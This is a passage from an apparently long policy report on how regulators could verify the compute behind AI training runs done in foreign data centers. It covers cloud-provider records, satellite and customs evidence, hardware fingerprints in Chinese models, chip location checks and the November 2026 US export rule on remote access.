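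Regulators have fewer options than prosecutors. An agency that another statute authorizes to issue subpoenas can use one to obtain basic facts about a customer, including its name, its means of payment, and the length and type of service. To get more detailed usage records, the agency generally needs the customer's consent or a court order connected to a criminal investigation. An American regulator checking a compute figure might therefore learn that the developer rented a cluster for 90 days, but would probably need the developer's consent to see the scheduler logs. It is less clear whether GPU-hours count as basic facts.

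An American regulator would also have no violation to investigate unless Congress passed a reporting law. Prosecutors have a stronger basis to investigate when they suspect an export-control crime, such as a developer illegally acquiring American chips.

Foreign governments can use the CLOUD Act only if they have an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. These agreements cover "serious crimes", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). Like most mutual legal assistance treaties, they therefore wouldn't help the AI Office check a compute figure.

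The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has the same limitation. Since August 18, 2026, judicial authorities in one member state have been able to order a provider established or represented in another to produce data. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that where the data is stored isn't decisive and that a company that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, providers have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order them to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30.

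These deadlines would suit a compute investigation well, but the regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, and the AI Office isn't a judicial authority. The regulation also covers only data about services offered in the EU, according to the text on EU Monitor. A cloud company could argue that renting a cluster in country B to a developer from country A isn't such a service, even if the company sells other services in the EU.

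### The unfinished American proposal

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies check their largest AI customers as banks check theirs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader version, which would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners.

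They would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that something was highly probable, so a company couldn't have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking. These reports would have been very helpful to a verifier because they would have come from the cloud company rather than the developer.

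Comments closed in April 2024, but Commerce never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as not enacted. The White House later revoked the 2023 order, one of the two executive orders behind the rule. The November 2026 export rule requires some customer checks, but on a different legal basis.

### Where the records run out

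Most of the reported Chinese deals would fall outside these American powers, since Indosat, Datasection, Aolani and Megaspeed aren't American companies. US courts could order one of them to produce records only if it had close enough ties to the United States. The 2024 proposal wouldn't have changed this for Datasection's Osaka cluster, because Datasection rents out chips it owns rather than reselling an American company's service.

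When a developer leases a whole cluster, even a cooperative cloud company may have no job records or chip counters to share, because the developer often controls the software that collects them. A landlord who rents out only the building has little besides the electricity bill, but a verifier could ask for a meter that takes readings more often. The building-level detector would be most useful in this case, if it works outside simulations.

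If the developer rents through a reseller, as Datasection's main customer does, the verifier needs the reseller's invoices too, possibly from another country.

A developer can also split the work among several providers. If it divided the running example equally among seven companies, it would use 20,000 chips at each for about 13 days, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. At 40% utilization, the chip time billed by each company would amount to about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. A rule that flagged any customer renting 20,000 connected chips would identify this developer at the first provider.

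The developer could avoid that rule by renting about 2,900 chips from each company for the full 90 days. But the seven clusters would have to exchange data over long distances, which would probably slow the training and increase the external traffic that providers meter. Providers would have to compare records to notice the pattern, as Egan and Heim proposed. Tan notes that customers can also use shell companies and disguise their internet addresses. Egan and Heim hoped that new US rules on disclosing company owners would help expose shell companies, but the US has since exempted domestic companies from them.

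### Confidentiality and the view from Washington

Developers have good reasons to object to cloud providers sharing records of their usage. A competitor who saw a developer's GPU-hours could estimate the size of that developer's next model and guess when it will be ready. Providers also have a reason to object, because privacy is part of the service they sell, and a provider that shared its customers' records could lose business to one that didn't.

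The information at risk depends on the type of record. Rahman and Tajdari's counters don't reveal code, training data or model weights. Faster physical measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used such signals to recover a model's structure and even its weights. Their own classifier worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so a verifier may be able to collect much less data than the probe can record.

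A regulator could first ask a cloud company for each large customer's GPU-hours and chip type, and request job records only if the total didn't match the developer's report. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends a similar split between general usage figures, which are available on request, and detailed records, which stay confidential unless needed for an investigation. The cloud company would have to keep the detailed records until the regulator had compared the totals.

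Some people argue that the United States should let Chinese companies keep renting American chips because this gives the US government useful information about their work. Tan describes the legal basis, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. If the US cut off access, Chinese developers might move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centers, where American investigators would learn much less.

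This argument is strongest for American cloud companies, and Tan thinks Chinese developers probably prefer data centers in other countries because the US government can collect less intelligence there. Tan acknowledges that the intelligence's value is also unclear. Even if American agencies learn how much compute Alibaba used in Malaysia, they may keep it secret, and the AI Office can't fine a developer based on evidence it hasn't seen.

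## Evidence visible from outside the data center

Verifiers can gather some evidence about a foreign training run without help from the cloud company or country B. Anyone can buy satellite images of a data center, compare two countries' customs figures, or download an open model and examine its weights. A verifier can use this evidence to set an upper bound on the compute a site could have supplied, and sometimes to identify the type of chip, but can rarely identify a single training run.

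### From cooling equipment to a ceiling on compute

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, uses this to estimate the size of data centers. Analysts identify the type of cooler on satellite images, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the capacity of each unit:

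IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the servers and network equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The number of chips is IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power.

The largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's database is in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts its IT power at 473 MW in October 2026, enough for a mix of H100s and B300s with the same total peak speed as 584,000 H100s. Based on the H100's 16-bit peak, the whole campus could perform at most 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization.

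Both the power and computing capacity figures could be wrong. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which here means 340 to 660 MW. Its analysts once mistook the type of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The capacity figure also depends on the chip type, which Epoch usually has to infer from what the owner was probably buying at the time. It assumes about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the two oldest Nusajaya buildings and about 1,300 for the newer ones. If the newer buildings also contained H100s, the total would fall from 584,000 H100-equivalents to about 320,000.

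The October figure is also partly a forecast. Four of the ten buildings still looked unfinished in April, and Epoch assumed they would take three months to complete and three more to reach full capacity. It estimated 240 MW and 282,000 H100-equivalents for the buildings already operating.

Permits and company statements can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch compared six estimates of total power per building, which ran from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. American air quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup generators. Other countries publish much less, so a verifier looking at Johor depends more on images and on what DayOne chooses to announce. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how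 to analyze the images, which makes it harder for a second team to check its work.

Electricity records would show a site's actual consumption, which Epoch AI says is typically 60–80% of capacity, but outsiders seldom get them. Malaysia's government could get them, and it plans a law that would use data centers' power consumption to catch chip smugglers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The article warns that variation in the chips' real power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the law.

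### Why a ceiling doesn't reveal a run

Nusajaya has the estimated computing power of 584,000 H100s. The running example uses 20,000, so the site could hold 29 such runs at once. From above, a building full of chips training one model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, let alone who rents them.

A ceiling can disprove only claims that are too high, but regulators mostly worry about developers who report too little. If the developer in the running example reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^25, both figures would be well below Nusajaya's ceiling, so it could not disprove either. The images are more useful for checking dates and places. For example, Nusajaya probably had less computing power in February 2026 than 400,000 H100s would provide, so a developer's claim to have trained on that many there that month would probably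 be false.

Many runs would also take place at sites nobody is watching. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and says that it can miss sites below 100 MW. The running example needs about 30 MW, and INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta probably need less than 5 MW, so both would fit in sites that small.

### Customs data and company disclosures

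In principle, customs records can show how many chips entered a country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling is one plausible explanation for the gap. If it is correct, a verifier who relied on Malaysia's import figures could count chips that had already left the country.

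Smugglers also lie on customs forms. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, declared as ordinary computer parts (The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026)). That seizure was worth about as much as all 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in trade data from 2023 to 2025. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the total because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

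To estimate the smuggling that records miss, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined indictments and press investigations with guesses about how much goes undetected. It estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is far too wide for checking any particular developer.

Figures for a single company can be more precise. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Alibaba reportedly finances, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. A successful count can also go out of date. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that data centers abroad installed Blackwell chips for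 DeepSeek, passed an inspection, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China.

Disclosures to investors can be better evidence than any of the above when they give a chip count. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly serves Tencent, is listed in Tokyo and has announced the size of its orders. Its 5,000 B200s in Osaka could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. This upper bound is much tighter than a satellite could provide, and it applies to a cluster with one main customer. However, it is still only an upper bound, and most cloud companies in the region publish nothing comparable.

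### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

A released model can contain evidence of the hardware its developer used. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher.

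Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers. Using the same settings and the same starting value, called the seed, reproduces the same numbers. A chip generates them on many parallel threads, and the number of threads affects where each number lands in the model. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the H100, H200 and H800, all from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, have 132 processor cores and use 270,336 threads. It lists 148 cores for the B200 and B300 and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, so each of the three groups arranges the numbers differently.

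Training then changes most of the weights, but some barely change, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data. Others keep a faint correlation with their starting values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best matched these traces of the starting values, then tested it on weights they had kept out of the search. For two of the models, they also reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips.

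| Model | Company | Released (2026) | Matching chips | Estimated chips for the run (wider range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
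| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | November | GB200 or GB300 | None given |

A false match by chance is very unlikely. With 6 trillion attempts, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. But that sample is small, and a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

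A more realistic worry is that other hardware could leave the same arrangement. The researchers found one candidate, AMD's MI300X, which an operator can configure to use 148 or 152 cores. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The model matched Nvidia in 363 of these and AMD in none. The same test couldn't rule out the MI300X for the other five models, but their developers would have had to configure a whole cluster of AMD chips in an unusual way, and the US also restricts exports of those chips to China.

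Independent work supports the idea that such traces survive. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that models kept a recognizable signature of their starting values after training on about 10 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but commercial models train on trillions of tokens, and the result doesn't establish that the signature would last that long.

None of the four companies appears to have replied publicly.

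The study shows which chips probably created the starting weights. Kimi K3's match is consistent with the White House allegation that Moonshot used GB300s, but it can't show whether those chips were in Thailand, whether Moonshot owned or rented them, or whether it also trained the model on them. DeepSeek's two matches are hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's account that it trains on chips it bought before the export bans, though that account may have been true of its earlier models.

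A company whose models match Hopper may still have Blackwell chips. The newest Tencent models that the researchers could read matched Hopper, although Tencent reportedly rents thousands of Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia. It may use those chips to serve users or for models it hasn't released.

The method will probably work less well from now on, because a developer that has read the study can create the starting weights on an older chip, which takes very little computing, and then train on Blackwells. A US official had already predicted in February that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If DeepSeek tried to, it missed the sign that this method detects.

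### Estimating compute from parameters and data

A released model helps outsiders estimate the total compute used to train it, which they can't determine from chip type alone. The estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, and anyone can count the parameters of a model with open weights. If a company offers the model only through a chatbot or an API, outsiders have to guess the parameter count from the model's speed and price.

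Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A verifier who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the EU threshold.

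The smaller figure is consistent with the GPU-hours DeepSeek disclosed. At 35% of an H800's 16-bit peak, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 2.6 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek disclosed 2.8 million. Unemployment Labs estimated the chip counts in the table the same way, assuming 35% utilization and, for most of the models, a run of two to three months. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

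However, DeepSeek had published its token count, which the weights don't contain. If a developer withholds or understates that number, the compute estimate will be wrong by the same proportion as the token count used. Owen notes that Unemployment Labs has little confidence in its own chip numbers. For Kimi K3, 1,000 to 8,000 chips running for 75 days in 16-bit arithmetic would perform between 5.7 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, the range would double and be entirely above the threshold.

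The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts. So if the token count is reported honestly, the result is closer to a minimum than a maximum, and it usefully complements an upper limit based on chips.

### Signals from the chips themselves

A chip could also send reports about itself to its maker or directly to a verifier. This requires software on the operator's machines but no inspector in country B.

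The simplest thing a chip can report is its location. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. This method would easily distinguish Johor from Shanghai. Johor and Singapore would be hard to tell apart, even though they are in different host countries, because they are so close that ordinary network delays would hide the difference.

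The check fails if the operator can copy the key or have another chip respond. Hardware attestation makes this harder. The chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with a key built in at the factory. The maker then compares the result with the correct values. Nvidia's H100 supports this, and its Blackwell chips have more security features for it.

Researchers are also testing ways to recognize a chip without a built-in key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) used tiny differences between chips to tell 24 H200s apart, in tests that took about three seconds each. Most repeat tests of the same chip gave similar results, but a few varied a lot. The error rate would have to be far lower in a real cluster, because 20,000 chips make about 200 million pairs that a verifier could confuse, compared with 276 pairs for 24 chips. The tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry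 on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) identify a chip's model but not the individual chip.

The most useful signal for checking a compute figure would be a signed usage report. Each chip would count its operations and sign the total, and the verifier would add up 20,000 totals. The sum would still include failed experiments and other models, as do the counters that cloud companies can read today, but the operator couldn't edit it. Nvidia's current product doesn't appear to offer such reports.

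That product is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia now offers free to owners, operators and tenants of its data center chips. The customer installs it, and it collects power, temperature and utilization readings. It also runs attestation checks daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100s in the running example. As Nvidia describes it, the attestation signature covers the chip's identity and configuration, while the utilization readings come through ordinary software on the host machine, which a dishonest operator could presumably alter.

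It is less clear whether Nvidia's technology can verify a chip's location. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quoted an Nvidia official who said that the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers could locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services do. Nvidia's launch announcement doesn't mention this feature, only that customers can group machines by the site where they enrolled them.

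### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced American chips abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. Options include location signals and periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits give operators time to move incriminating equipment, as nuclear inspectors learned long ago.

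In early December 2026 the bill was not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to that bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)), though the report doesn't specify which ones.

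The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its existing software makes Foster's account more believable than the association's.

Even a perfect location check would do little to verify training compute. If a Beijing laboratory rents chips in Johor, every chip would pass because it is at the location listed in the export papers. The check would mainly help a verifier confirm that the 20,000 chips on an invoice exist and are still in country B. The US could also require usage reports as a condition of its export licenses.

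Security and sovereignty objections are harder to dismiss than the technical ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns about verification functions, and that it is unclear whether Nvidia could disable a chip remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, according to The Decoder. It has also made the Fleet Intelligence agent open source and read-only, so customers can see what data it sends. This addresses much of the concern about hidden functions in the agent, but anyone with the readings could still learn when a developer was training and on how many chips.

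Malaysia might reasonably object to an American company keeping a live inventory of its data centers on US government orders. As a compromise, the host state could run the servers that time the chips' replies and share the results with foreign verifiers. The AI Office would need an agreement like this anyway, because neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act gives it a right to see the data.

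## Conditions attached to US chip export licenses

The US government can use export licenses to demand information about a chip before allowing its export and to require the buyer to keep reporting afterward. A license permits a particular shipment to a particular buyer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, can attach conditions that last as long as the buyer has the chips.

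The supplier state therefore has leverage over machines in country B that the EU and the developer's home state lack. A November 2026 rule uses this leverage to control who rents large clusters abroad. Under the rule, the bureau should learn a good deal about who owns and rents chips, but very little about what anyone trains on them.

### How a license binds the buyer

Suppose shipping H100s to country B requires a license, and the cloud company in the running example orders 20,000 of them. The exporter, perhaps Nvidia or a server maker, applies to the bureau and names the buyer, the site and the intended use. The bureau can approve the sale on condition that the buyer doesn't resell the chips, bars certain customers from using them and reports regularly on where the chips are. The exporter has to tell the buyer which conditions apply to it, and the bureau can require the buyer to accept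 them in writing.

A buyer that breaks a license condition violates US export law, even if it is a foreign company acting in country B. For a large order, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction. At $30,000 a chip, the order in the example is worth $600 million, so the fine could reach $1.2 billion. The US would struggle to collect that from a company with no American assets. It could more easily put the company on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and cut off further chips and spare parts. This would badly hurt a cloud company that wants to grow, but not a shell company set up to buy a single cluster.

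US rules also count a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country as a "transfer". A chip can therefore need a new license if its owner starts using it for something else, even if the chip is not moved.

### Why renting chips was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that a company selling computing power over a network is not exporting anything, because giving access "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* quotes the opinion. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

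Since November 2023, the bureau has required a license to ship advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that confirmed this. A Chinese developer that wanted its own machines in a rented Malaysian building therefore needed a licensed shipment, while one that rented identical machines from a Malaysian owner did not.

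According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2025 that even renting out advanced chips for AI training could require a license if doing so might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. The requirement depended on the customer's purpose, which a cloud company often doesn't know.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, some of which placed useful duties on buyers. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, an exception for limited quantities required the buyer to sign a certification, which had to reach the bureau within 30 days of the shipment, and to tell the bureau when it hit its annual limit. Shipments of about 200 H100s or more under this exception required advance notice. The US never enforced the rule, and the Trump administration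 announced in May 2025 that it would drop it.

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access as well as exports and transfers, and penalize violations (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Support grew partly because new chip controls had exposed what many people saw as a gap in the bureau's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

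In August 2026, soon after the White House accused Moonshot of using banned chips in Thailand, the bureau's enforcement arm began reviewing Chinese access to Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, relays a Bloomberg report that officials were making two lists, one of countries with black markets that sent chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies legally used chips remotely. The Commerce Department had already shelved a draft rule that would have curbed sales to Malaysia and Thailand, but the November rule later included both countries.

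### Who needs a license under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but the bureau can still revise it after public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The bureau didn't write the rule; the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

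The rule's main provision requires a company to get a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These customers are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which the rule calls Country Group D:5, include China.

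The rule applies regardless of where the data center is located, the nationality of the cloud company, or where the customer is incorporated, so Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can't avoid it through their Cayman Islands holding companies. It also covers "indirect" access, and data centers must check who owns or controls their customers. Datasection, the Japanese company that reportedly serves Tencent through a Tokyo intermediary, would therefore have to check who gets access through the intermediary.

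US export law normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a little American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so the rules also cover chips inside a Taiwanese server.

The bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright. In the running example, the cluster needs a license if country A is China, but the provision doesn't apply if country A is France, however large the training run is.

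### The threshold in chips

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. It is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same. Measuring in TPP therefore doesn't require knowing which number format a customer uses, whereas measuring in FLOP would.

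It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. At 40% utilization, those chips would need about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The reported offshore clusters are all well above the US threshold:

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the US threshold | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta | 92 million | 8 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
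| Datasection's 5,000 B200s in Osaka | 180 million | 15 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Running example, 20,000 H100s | 317 million | 26 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

TPP measures speed, so a customer below the US threshold of 12 million TPP can still accumulate a lot of compute over time. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay below that threshold and perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold. Few developers would wait two years for one model, but a verifier still can't treat everything below the US threshold as irrelevant.

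A developer might also try to divide its chips among several sites. To limit this, the rule adds up the computing power a customer uses across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. To rent 20,000 H100s in lots too small to count, a developer would need at least 27 data centers, and it would have to connect them to train one model, which might make them linked. It is less clear whether sites belonging to 27 unrelated companies would form "a unified whole" just because one customer's software ran on all of them.

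### Changes of use, existing deals and recommender systems

The rule still applies after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 20,000 H100s to serve local banks, then loses the banks and offers the cluster to a laboratory in Beijing. The owner or operator needs a license for the new use, even though the chips haven't moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale. If the operator applies, a verifier could learn of the new customer before training starts.

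Data centers that were already serving these customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop serving them or "face future export restrictions". A Chinese developer that already had the cluster in the running example could have started its 90-day run on November 19 and finished it by the deadline. The operator has to obtain the license within the 90 days, not just apply for one, so a slow review could cause an honest company to miss the deadline.

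EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports an exemption for access used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos an app shows its users. The exemption comes with reporting requirements.

ByteDance could benefit more than most companies, because TikTok depends on a recommender system. In most other cases the rule depends on the customer's identity, but here it depends on what the customer trains, so someone has to establish that a cluster supposedly training TikTok's recommender isn't also training a language model. The power and telemetry classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 mostly distinguish training from other work, rather than one kind of model from another, so the operator would need job records or have to rely on the customer's word.

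### Five countries and the reports to Washington

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them. The bureau says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Shipments to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this requirement, subject to reporting conditions.

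Published accounts differ on who must file these reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that companies with US headquarters must file them every month. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, which fits better with how export rules usually work. Both descriptions can apply to the same company. If Microsoft ships servers to its own data center in Johor, it is both the exporter and the buyer. If an American server maker ships them to Microsoft, the server maker must file the report under Morrison Foerster's reading.

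| Situation | Who files | What the bureau receives |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data center that will serve covered Chinese customers above the threshold | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | License application |
| Existing chips that the owner wants to use for such customers | Owner, operator or whoever makes the transfer | License application |
| A data center that already served such customers before the rule | Data center | License application, with approval needed by February 17, 2027 |
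| Chips going to a US-headquartered company in one of the five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Reports, monthly according to Stan |
| Chips going to any other company in the five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | License application |

The rule's summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements" for the US-headquartered companies. A company shipping chips can reliably report the chip model, quantity, buyer and delivery address, but it often doesn't know who will rent the chips. With a year of such reports, the bureau could still start to build an inventory of American companies' new chips in Johor, which would give it more information than satellite images can.

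The exemption doesn't lift the control on Chinese customers. If an American cloud company ships 20,000 H100s to Johor knowing it will rent them to Alibaba, it still needs a license. If it plans to rent them to a French developer, it only has to make sure the shipment reports are in order.

### Licenses for the Gulf and for China

In the Gulf states, much can depend on the terms of individual licenses. The UAE and Saudi Arabia already needed licenses for advanced chips before the November rule. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements that the bureau would oversee.

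The announcement didn't say what the companies had to report. They might send the US government a count of their chips once a year, or the name and GPU-hours of every customer each month. The difference matters because 35,000 of these chips could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, more than four times the total in the running example. The US and the UAE had already agreed on customer checks for the Abu Dhabi campus, so G42's reports may well identify customers, but a foreign regulator can't rely on that without seeing the license.

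The US has published more about its conditions for sales to China itself. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing license applications for certain chips going to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The change covers chips up to about the level of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

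An independent laboratory in the United States must first test the chips to confirm that they don't exceed the limits. For each product, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of chips shipped to China can't exceed half that of chips shipped to American customers. The buyer must also screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

These conditions would help a verifier with the first two terms of the compute formula, because the laboratory tests the chips' speed and the exporter has to count them. But the conditions apply to data centers in China, whose data laws restrict sending records to foreign authorities. The bureau can refuse a second shipment if the first buyer won't answer its questions, which is probably its best way to get an answer.

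### What a verifier could learn from a license file

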